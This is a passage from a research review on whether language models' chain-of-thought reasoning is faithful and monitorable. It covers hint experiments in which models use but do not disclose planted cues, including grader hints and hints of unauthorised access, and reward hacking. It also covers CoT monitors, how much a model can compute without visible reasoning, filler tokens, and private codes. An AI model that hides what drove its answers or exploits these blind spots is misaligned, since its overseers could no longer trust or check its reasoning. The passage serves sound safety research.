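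Truncation tests can also make later reasoning seem irrelevant when it could still change the outcome. Suppose the assistant deletes the folder in 95 percent of runs when researchers cut off its reasoning after "by far the largest". If allowed to continue, it might still write "but deletion is permanent" in one run out of five and ask the user instead. Even if every continuation ended in deletion, later text that the model didn't write might still have prevented it.

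### Hints that models use but don't mention

To test completeness, researchers can plant a factor in the prompt, check that it changed the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position. Across the biases in the study, accuracy on a suite of tasks fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering and argued for whatever answer the model gave, including wrong ones. The bias shaped the explanations too, so it could have affected the answers partly through them.

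Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning-trained models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their results and reuses their six types of hint. In Young's version, a model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint, then again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If it switches to the hinted answer, Young counts the hint as having influenced it and checks whether the reasoning acknowledges this. The hints are:

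- an expert's opinion
- a claim that the model gave this answer before
- a visual pattern, such as the hinted answer always coming first
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- information about what the automatic grader will accept
- an answer that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 percent of the hints that influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 percent. They also studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. According to Young, reinforcement learning made models use such hints more, but the models mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time. Training that rewarded only the final result improved disclosure modestly, then stopped helping.

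Young tested 12 newer and older models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. A separate procedure searched for keywords, such as "professor", and accepted any match. If it found none, three other models voted on whether the reasoning relied on the hint. These are some of the results:

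| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

The two columns differ partly because a text can mention a hint without admitting that the model relied on it. When the hint was an expert's opinion, the keyword procedure accepted 97 percent of the texts, but Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only 54 percent. Many models seem to have mentioned the professor but then presented the answer as their own work, which misdescribed the hint's role. Neither measure is fully reliable, though. For metadata hints, the keyword procedure accepted fewer texts than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

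DeepSeek-R1's 75 percent is also far above the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the gap, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than any single rate. In Young's study, models disclosed hints about the grader or unauthorised access nearly 80 percent of the time, but disclosed hints about an answer they had supposedly given earlier only 36 percent of the time. The number of parameters a model used per token explained little of the variation.

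Readers who see only the final reply learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87 percent of the time, and the final reply mentioned it about 29 percent of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and 0 percent.

These experiments can show that a text is incomplete but not that it is complete, because a model that always mentioned the planted hint might still leave out other things that influenced it.

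A model may also leave something out of its reasoning just because a short text can't include everything. To test this, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* sampled many reasoning texts for each question and looked for at least one that mentioned the hint. For Google's small Gemma 3 model, the chance of finding one in 16 attempts was close to 90 percent with the professor hint. With metadata hints or visual markers, more attempts hardly raised the small models' chances of mentioning them. This suggests that the model could often have mentioned the professor hint, though the study's automated judge made many mistakes. A monitor that reads only one text may still get one that leaves the hint out.

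### What an imperfect text is good for

Barez and colleagues conclude that reasoning text is not enough to explain a model's behaviour without further checks. They call a text faithful only if its steps are sound, its conclusion depends on those steps, and it discloses all the relevant causes. It need not match the internal computation one-to-one. The 2026 version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a faithful explanation as a correct "causal abstraction" of the computation, roughly a simplified but accurate account of what depends on what. The 2025 version estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

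Models can silently correct mistakes in their written reasoning. For example, a model may write that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16, then use the correct length of 13 without mentioning the change. Barez and colleagues take this as one sign that the answer came from computation outside the written steps.

But ignoring a faulty text can be the right thing to do. Suppose researchers edit the disk assistant's reasoning to say that the user has confirmed there is another copy of the backups, when the user has said no such thing. If the assistant follows the conversation instead and asks before deleting, as the user would want, it will score worse on a test that rewards dependence on the reasoning. The model might also never have written the inserted text, so we may not learn much from the result about the reasoning it writes itself.

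This reply is a better defense of the model's action than of its text, because someone who reads that the hypotenuse is 16 will still be wrong about how the model got its answer. Ideally, the model would write that it had made a mistake and then correct it.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks instead whether the written reasoning contains enough information to catch behaviour that developers care about. The professor, metadata and grader hints are so simple that the models METR tested could extract the answer in a single forward pass, without needing to write about them. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were hard maths problems with whole-number answers. Without a clue, the models had failed each problem in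 all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue.

METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to work out the clue. The model plausibly failed both to show its main steps and to acknowledge the clue in only three of them. METR deliberately used a relaxed standard. A model could pass even if it said it had seen the calculation in a dream, as long as it wrote the calculation out. The text would misstate where the calculation came from, but a reader could still see what the model was doing.

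METR also had OpenAI's o3 model read the questions and reasoning, without the clues, and decide whether the model being tested had used one. o3 caught 99.3 percent of the cases in which it had, and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the runs in which the tested model had solved the problem itself. It caught about 99 percent even when the clue was simple enough to need no written reasoning, although models often failed to mention those clues. A reader can therefore still detect that a model used a clue when its written reasoning is incomplete.

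METR's test was artificial in some ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt to make models rely on them. That prompt may also have made the models write about the clues more openly. METR made modest attempts to offset this with prompts that encouraged models to hide what they were doing, and the results held up.

The setting probably helped the detector too. When a model answers a very hard maths problem without a real solution, the gap in its reasoning is easy to see. But deleting a folder doesn't require working anything out, so the reasoning of an assistant that did it because of a stray note might look just like that of one that acted on the folder's size.

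## What a model can work out without written reasoning

In METR's tests, models could use the simplest clues without writing anything down. When a task is too hard for that, a model has to work through part of it in writing. Researchers have looked for the limit of what models can do without written reasoning, both by proving what transformers can compute and by making real models answer immediately.

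### Tracking a folder through a list of swaps

Suppose the disk in the running example has five numbered slots, and the backups folder starts in slot 2. A log lists six swaps: 2 with 5, 1 with 3, 5 with 4, 4 with 1, 3 with 5, and 1 with 3. A reader can find the folder by following it through the swaps. It goes to slot 5, stays there, goes to 4, then to 1, stays there, and ends up in 3. Whether a swap moves the folder depends on where the folder is by then, so the reader has to finish each step before starting the next.

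By contrast, six people could count the swaps that involve slot 5 by each checking one line of the log at the same time and then adding up their results. A log with 10,000 lines would need many more people but hardly any more time. A computation's depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, and its width is the amount of work that can happen at the same time.

Tracking the folder takes less depth than one round per swap, because two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement of the five slots, which someone can work out without knowing where the folder is. Three people working at the same time could turn the six swaps into three rearrangements, and two more rounds would combine those into one, for a total of three rounds instead of six. A thousand swaps would take only ten rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps.

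A transformer has plenty of width because it processes all positions at once, but its depth is limited by its number of layers, which stays the same however long the input is. *Ceiling of a Task* measured the effect of depth by training small transformers on a similar problem, combining a list of rearrangements drawn from a set of 60. Networks with two layers kept the running result correct for about 8 items, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight for about 110. This limit rose faster than the number of layers, which suggests that the networks combine items in groups, as the three people did. For a given number of layers, the limit stayed about the same however long the list was.

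### What written steps add

If the model writes "5, 5, 4, 1, 1, 3" as it goes through the log, each forward pass needs only the last number and the next swap. A longer log then doesn't make any single pass harder.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They show that a transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ tokens can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ simple logic gates, such as AND and OR, can compute. They also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. A few layers were enough when the transformers wrote out their steps, but otherwise they needed many layers or failed.

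How much the writing helps depends on how its length grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work this out for an input of $n$ tokens:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About $\log n$ | At most, problems that need very little memory |
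| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking the folder |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The circuits in the first row can contain gates that count, so they can easily answer the question about slot 5. Merrill and Sabharwal show that these circuits can't track the folder through logs of every length, provided a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true. Li and colleagues avoid the conjecture by assuming that the network stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real models do. One forward pass then falls into a smaller class of circuits without counting gates, and those circuits provably can't combine long lists of rearrangements.

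Both results are about what happens as the input grows without limit. They don't show at what length a particular model will start to fail, or that it will fail on an input as short as six swaps.

### When the text has to carry part of the work

Suppose a model solves 90 percent of a set of problems when it reasons in writing, and no computation as shallow as a few forward passes could solve more than 20 percent. Then at least 70 points of its accuracy must depend on what it wrote. *Ceiling of a Task* proves this for all transformers, regardless of training. The "ceiling" is the best accuracy that any such shallow computation can reach. If researchers replace the reasoning with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as dots or a copy of the question, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.

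The study tested this on its set of 60 rearrangements, where guessing succeeds 1.7 percent of the time. Small transformers that had learned to write out the running result were right every time on lists of up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent.

Nobody knows the limit of what models can solve without written reasoning on ordinary maths problems, but researchers can replace the reasoning with filler and measure how many problems the models still solve. When they did this with four open-weight reasoning-trained models, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems. The models still solved 13 to 33 percent of the problems, so they may not have needed the reasoning for those. One of the models, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on problems from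 the 2024 AIME, a harder competition.

A drop like this can have causes other than too little depth. The researchers also gave Qwen3-32B a version of the rearrangement problem in words, about rotating an object. When the problem had four rotations, the model succeeded 62 percent of the time with written reasoning and at most 3 percent without it. The two-layer networks could handle about eight items in one pass, and Qwen3-32B has many more layers, so its failure is probably due to its training rather than its depth. The steps a model needs to write out therefore depend partly on what it has learned to do without writing, and further training can change that.

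The argument shows that some of the text a model writes affects what it does next, but we can infer little from it about what that text means. A model could write "plum" for slot 1 and "kite" for slot 2 and track the folder just as well. It could also track the folder in plain numbers while giving a false reason for tracking it. *Ceiling of a Task* states that its theorems don't require the reasoning to be readable or faithful.

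*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a separate reason to expect readable text. Models first learn to predict human writing, so they tend to use words the way people do. Reinforcement learning then rewards text for being useful, and the authors expect the argument to weaken if developers greatly scale up reinforcement learning.

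Whether a model must write out its reasoning before acting depends largely on how hard the choice is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits can't solve a standard form of the planning problem, in which an agent must choose a series of actions whose results are uncertain. A model that had to plan many moves ahead would therefore probably have to write down some of the plan. The disk assistant's choice doesn't require such planning, so the necessity argument doesn't imply that the assistant must write anything first.

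### How deep current models are

Counting layers measures depth only roughly, because one layer involves many operations and layers differ between designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the network down into operations on at most two numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of these operations that doesn't pass through readable text. Adding eight numbers counts as three steps, because pairs can be added at the same time.

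For Google's Gemma 3 models, this gives at most 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. The largest has 27 times as many parameters but only about 2.6 times the depth, so most of the extra parameters add width.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and an input of $S$ tokens:

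$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

A network with 60 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and an input of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$, where the logarithms of the vector length and input length are 13 and 17. Doubling the input adds only 60 steps, while doubling the layers doubles the total. Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open-weight models that reason in ordinary text, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Their measure counts reasoning text as readable even if training has garbled it, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow it.

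Other designs could raise the limit quickly. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, which multiplies the depth of that block by the number of loops. Some experimental models feed a vector back into the network in place of a written token. If the network above did this a thousand times in a row, its depth would be over five million.

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be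 two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

### How much models get done without writing

The theorems don't establish how much a given model can work out without written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this for 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. They used 43 benchmarks on subjects including maths, coding, factual knowledge and tool use, and prevented the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

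For every question, they recorded or estimated how long a person would need with pen, paper and a calculator. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time $t$ rises:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

The model's time horizon is the value of $t$ at which this chance is one half, which happens when $\log t = a/b$. GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about three minutes. Horizons doubled about every 373 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend holds, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

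Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve it. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, so it can often answer without written reasoning when o3-mini needed a page or two. A long chain of thought from one model therefore doesn't show that another model would need one.

These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for some benchmarks, and some questions test factual recall, which takes a model very little reasoning. The horizon also doesn't directly measure depth, because three minutes of human work may consist of many small steps that a network can do in parallel. The figures may also be too low, since reasoning-trained models aren't used to answering immediately and might do better with other prompts.

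Horizons with written reasoning doubled about twice as fast as those without it, every 182 days by an earlier estimate for software tasks. Ward and colleagues found the two trends separated after GPT-4 and credit written reasoning with most of the progress since then. So the part of the work done in writing has grown faster than the unwritten part, though both have grown.

GPT-6 Astra may have changed this. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post from September 2026, describes a test in which Astra's horizon without reasoning was roughly four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. If Pachocki is right about Astra's depth, depth alone doesn't predict the horizon well. Better training could account for some of the gain. The result also comes from a separate test, so we can't multiply GPT-5.5's three minutes by four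 to estimate Astra's horizon.

Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction, or which of several visible options to take. Choosing between deleting a folder and asking the user is one such decision. They think three minutes is probably too little for complex long-term plans, such as colluding with other copies of the model.

### Dots in place of reasoning

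Reasoning text also lengthens the input, and each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute. To separate this benefit from that of the words' meaning, researchers put filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed how dots could help in principle. They gave a small four-layer transformer a list of number pairs and asked whether any three of them add up to zero in each position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. One way to find out is to add every two items and check whether a third completes the sum. At each dot, the network can add two items in one layer and look for the third in the next. The network learned to get every answer right with dots but did poorly without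 them.

The network learned to use the dots only from examples that the researchers had specially prepared to break the problem into parallel parts. Examples in which later steps built on earlier results didn't teach it to do so. Pfau and colleagues also cited earlier tests in which the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it.

Dots let a network do more computation in parallel, but they don't add depth. Each dot is the same token whatever the network computes there, so nothing computed in the last layer can return to the first. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers with enough filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Looping the layers adds depth and lets them solve harder problems. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) finds that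 such results hold across several versions of attention and network width, and depend mainly on depth and numerical precision. If the standard conjecture is right, no amount of filler will let a network of fixed depth track the folder through arbitrarily long logs.

Newer models can use filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits this finding to Ryan Greenblatt, who had recent models answer immediately after a stretch of counting. On questions that require combining three facts, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent. On fairly easy competition maths, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45 to 51 percent.

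Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and report gains of up to 13 percentage points. One task had five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and another was to multiply two four-digit numbers. These are some of the results when the filler counted from 1 to 100:

| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
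|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6%, 14.1% | 77.0%, 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic with filler, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler into its replies themselves, and they warn that selection effects may have distorted this figure. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8 percent of the arithmetic problems without filler, so it had almost no room to improve.

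### Does the filler give the model room to compute?

Filler gives a model extra positions it could use to work on the problem, but it also moves the answer further from the question, gives the model other tokens to attend to, and may affect what kind of reply the model produces. Any of these changes could explain why models do better with filler.

Baherwani and colleagues found signs of these other effects. In one test, they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, so the network couldn't use those positions to work on the question. Filler still improved multiplication when the prompt contained no worked examples. It must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the network spread its attention or where the answer appeared.

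The kind of filler also mattered, although any kind provides extra positions. Qwen3-235B was tested with 17 types, including digits of pi and lists of animals. The types that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had five or ten. With some word lists, the larger Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy fell from about 90 percent to nearly zero. The model had often written something long instead of using the short answer format, which has little to do with how much room it had to compute.

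Brauer and colleagues have better evidence that models compute while processing filler. They tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to about 72 percent on these questions, and from 31 to 61 percent on small systems of equations. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler didn't help at all when placed before the question, where the network can't yet draw on the question.

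They then looked for intermediate results with the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to activations from a middle layer to show which tokens they would make most likely. On questions that add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared early in the filler and the second later. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared, but the sum did not.

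The researchers also tested whether the model uses these values. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied the cached keys and values at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's. This raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the second run's ranking of possible answers. In 13 percent of pairs, the model gave that answer.

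The location of the transplant mattered too. On questions with two facts, transplanting the whole filler region moved the other answer up by 70 places. Transplanting just the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to decode moved it up by 65 places, while transplanting the remaining 41 positions moved it up by only 12 places. A general change in format or attention would be unlikely to produce an effect that depends so much on position.

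The transplants show that the models use values stored at the filler positions, but they don't quite show that this is why accuracy improves. Without filler, the model computes the same sort of values at the answer position, and filler may partly move that work to the filler positions. In DeepSeek V3, attention from the answer to the question did fall, from a peak of 15.8 percent to between 3 and 4 percent, while attention to the filler rose. But filler placed before the question failed to help, and together with the transplants, this makes extra computation the most likely explanation on these tasks. Something else must explain the result of Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication test. We need a further test to know which explanation accounts for a given gain in accuracy.

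Even when models compute over filler, the process seems to differ from written reasoning. On the systems of equations, Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers as in a single pass without filler, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This comparison covers one task and relies on averaged pictures, but it fits the theory that filler adds width and written steps add depth.

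## Whether the meaning of the written words matters

Suppose a model is using a log of swaps to track the backups folder, and it writes, "The folder moves to slot 5, stays there, then moves to slot 4." Saying that these words matter could mean that the model needs to write tokens of some kind, that it needs the information about where the folder is, or that it uses the words in their ordinary English sense.

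Filler such as dots can help a model even though it holds no information about the problem. A code that used "kite" to mean slot 2 would hold such information, but not in the ordinary English meaning of the word. The difference matters for monitoring, because someone who reads a model's reasoning can't use information in a code they don't know.

### The whiteboard and the Catalan numbers

Levy and colleagues compare a model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results but not the mental arithmetic behind them, and they might use private abbreviations, so a visitor could easily misread the board. A model likewise has only the text so far to work from, so Levy and colleagues call their view "State over Tokens".

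Their main example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which turn up in many counting problems. It finds each number from the earlier ones:

$$C_0 = 1, \qquad C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

The program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, and then adds 1×14, 1×5, 2×2, 5×1 and 14×1 to get 42. It needs every number on the list, but the list doesn't show how it multiplied and added them. Another program could work out two numbers at a time and write only the second of each pair, leaving 1, 5, 42. A third could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten from every number it reads. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would subtract ten from 52 to report 42. This list works as well as the original, but a reader who took 24 for a Catalan number would be wrong.

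The sentences a model writes might encode something other than their ordinary meaning. Levy and colleagues suggest, for example, that "I need to reconsider this approach" could encode something unrelated to reconsidering.

The example proves that reasoning text can be useful without being a correct explanation, but not that any language model uses a private code. Somebody has to write the add-ten program on purpose, and it does extra work at every step for no benefit. Levy and colleagues leave open whether language models use such a code, but they suggest, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, that training on human writing may favour ordinary meanings.

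Some evidence supports this hypothesis. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo et al. found that models can reason much less accurately in a cipher, even when they can translate it into English. Models do better with ciphers that are common in their training data, such as rot13, which shifts each letter 13 places. Further training on a cipher improves their accuracy only slowly. But the researchers chose these ciphers, and a code that developed gradually during training might be easier for a model to use.

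*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often mix random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning, then answer coherently. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* reports far more readable reasoning from R1 when the same research code was run through a different hosting company. The nonsense could be a private language, but some of it may have come from the way the first company ran the model.

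### Numbers without sentences

In arithmetic, a model's written reasoning can work about as well without English words. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on long multiplication and on finding the best path through a grid of numbers. When they cut the multiplication examples down to numbers and symbols, the model did about as well as with full sentences, and sometimes better. Packing each intermediate result into a single vector also worked about as well for multiplication, but it lowered accuracy by up to 9 percent on the grid problem, where the numbers were larger.

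The researchers also changed single numbers in the model's working. One problem was 8493 times 7, which is 59451. When they changed a carried 2 to a 4, the model wrote 59471, which is the result of using the altered carry. Such changes more often failed to affect the answer when the model was multiplying by 1, because it tended to copy the other number and ignore the carry.

So the model used the digits for their numerical values, while the words around them made little difference. Long multiplication is an easy case, though, because the numbers contain all the information needed for the next step. A consideration such as "Deletion is permanent" is expressed entirely in words, so removing them would remove the consideration too.

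*Ceiling of a Task* also scrambled the four open-weight models' reasoning on maths problems instead of replacing it with filler. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the reasoning, even though the answer still appeared in 33 to 45 percent of the shuffled texts. The models therefore need more than the right tokens in any order. The small effect of shuffling sentences doesn't show that the order of the argument is unimportant, because one sentence in the finished reasoning usually states the answer and the model only has to find it.

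### Learning from the wrong maze

Some surprising results come from training models on reasoning that belongs to a different problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Some models learned to write only the path. Others learned to write a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, before the path. The trace listed each cell the algorithm considered, with the distance from the start and an estimate of the distance left. A third group learned to write the A* trace of a different, randomly chosen maze, followed by the correct path for the maze they were given.

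The models in this table trained on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, so the other four columns test them on unfamiliar kinds. Only the mazes in the last two columns can have loops. The figures are percentages of mazes solved. The bottom half is for Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model.

| Model and training | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, path only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
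| From scratch, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, path only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Among the models trained from scratch, those trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and far better than those trained without traces. When trained on Searchformer mazes, the swapped-trace model scored higher than the correct-trace model on all five kinds of maze, including 95.4 percent to 62.1 percent on Drunkard's Walk. None of the traces that the swapped-trace models wrote were valid for the maze they were solving. Reinforcement learning raised the Wilson-trained swapped-trace model's score on Wilson mazes to 99.5 percent, above the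 correct-trace model's 89.6 percent, but its traces were still all invalid.

A model that learned perfectly from swapped traces would write traces that held no information about the current maze. The benefit would then have to come from something else, such as the extra positions or what the model learned about mazes in general while training on traces. Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters more than correctness. In a smaller experiment, swapping a few of the training traces lowered accuracy, but swapping all of them left it at or above the original level.

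### Where swapped traces stop working

A later study by some of the same researchers got a different result on maths. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed up to 15 operations and always had a whole-number answer from 0 to 22. With traces from unrelated problems, a model still solved 82 percent of problems with up to 15 operations, but most of the ones it solved were short. It solved nearly every problem with four operations or fewer, 30 percent of those with eleven, and 20 percent of those with fifteen.

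On problems with 23 operations, which were longer than any in training, the model with swapped traces got 17 percent right, compared with 58 percent for the model with correct traces. Answering zero every time would score about 15 percent. Swapped traces thus seem to have been harmless only when the problems were easy enough to solve without useful written steps, which fits the argument about depth. The mazes may differ because their answer is a long path, so a model can work through some of the problem while writing it, which it can't do when the answer is a single number.

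Reasoning traces didn't have to be correct derivations to be useful. When Puduppully and colleagues shuffled tokens in 10 percent of the sentences in the training traces, accuracy hardly changed, even on the longest problems, although none of the traces the model wrote passed the researchers' validity checks. When they shuffled tokens in 30 percent of the sentences, accuracy on problems with 23 operations fell to 28 percent. Even the model trained only on correct traces wrote invalid ones before 31.6 percent of its right answers on the hardest problems. Some kinds of invalidity matter less than others, since a step that uses the wrong quantity fails the check even if that quantity happens to have the same value as the right one. The researchers reject the conclusion that chain of thought doesn't matter.

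### From toy models to pretrained ones

The small maze models had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and had not been trained on English. They learned a word like "close" only from its role in the traces, so they had no earlier habit that could conflict with a swapped trace. A pretrained model has already learned from an enormous amount of text in which later sentences usually depend on the meaning of earlier ones.

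Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on A* traces written in plain sentences, and describe the results as largely consistent with their other findings. They point out that training on swapped traces greatly improved the original model, which solved 1.3 percent of Wilson mazes. But training on paths alone improved it just as much. Compared with training on paths alone, swapped traces didn't help on the first three kinds of maze and lowered accuracy on Drunkard's Walk, while correct traces raised accuracy on DFS mazes from 78.2 to 99.3 percent. The benefit of irrelevant traces seems to have disappeared in the pretrained model, while relevant traces did help.

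This is one experiment on one model, and Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before, so it is weak evidence that large models get their gains from meaningless text. Valmeekam and colleagues argue only that reasoning tokens don't need to have a meaning people can interpret, though one of the researchers, Subbarao Kambhampati, also objects to calling the tokens "thinking".

### Longer and shorter versions of the same reasoning

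If extra tokens helped regardless of content, a wordy version of an argument should work better than a short one. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested this using texts as the models wrote them. They had 25 models answer the same maths questions many times, then paired short texts with texts at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan, using a language model to judge whether the plans matched. The plans had to match because models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly, which makes length look harmful.

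For 13 reasoning-trained models from various developers, the longer texts were half a point less accurate on MATH-500. Five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models gained 1.9 points with longer texts, and five models without reasoning training showed no clear change. Where longer texts were more accurate, the extra text more often checked the work, for instance by substituting the answer into the equation. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference. Length alone therefore helps little within this range, though the shorter texts may already have been long enough to give the models all the computation they needed.

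In a second experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote reasoning to be concise or verbose while keeping the same calculations. In one problem, someone has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles what is left. The concise version is three lines, starting with "6 + 8 = 14", and the verbose version describes each step in a sentence. The researchers masked the numbers so that the model couldn't copy the answer, then had it complete the problem. Across eight benchmarks, the four models usually scored higher with the verbose version, typically by 1 to 4 points. But OLMo-2-7B gained 27.6 points on a task about joining letters, and Qwen3-30B lost 20.6 on one about coin flips.

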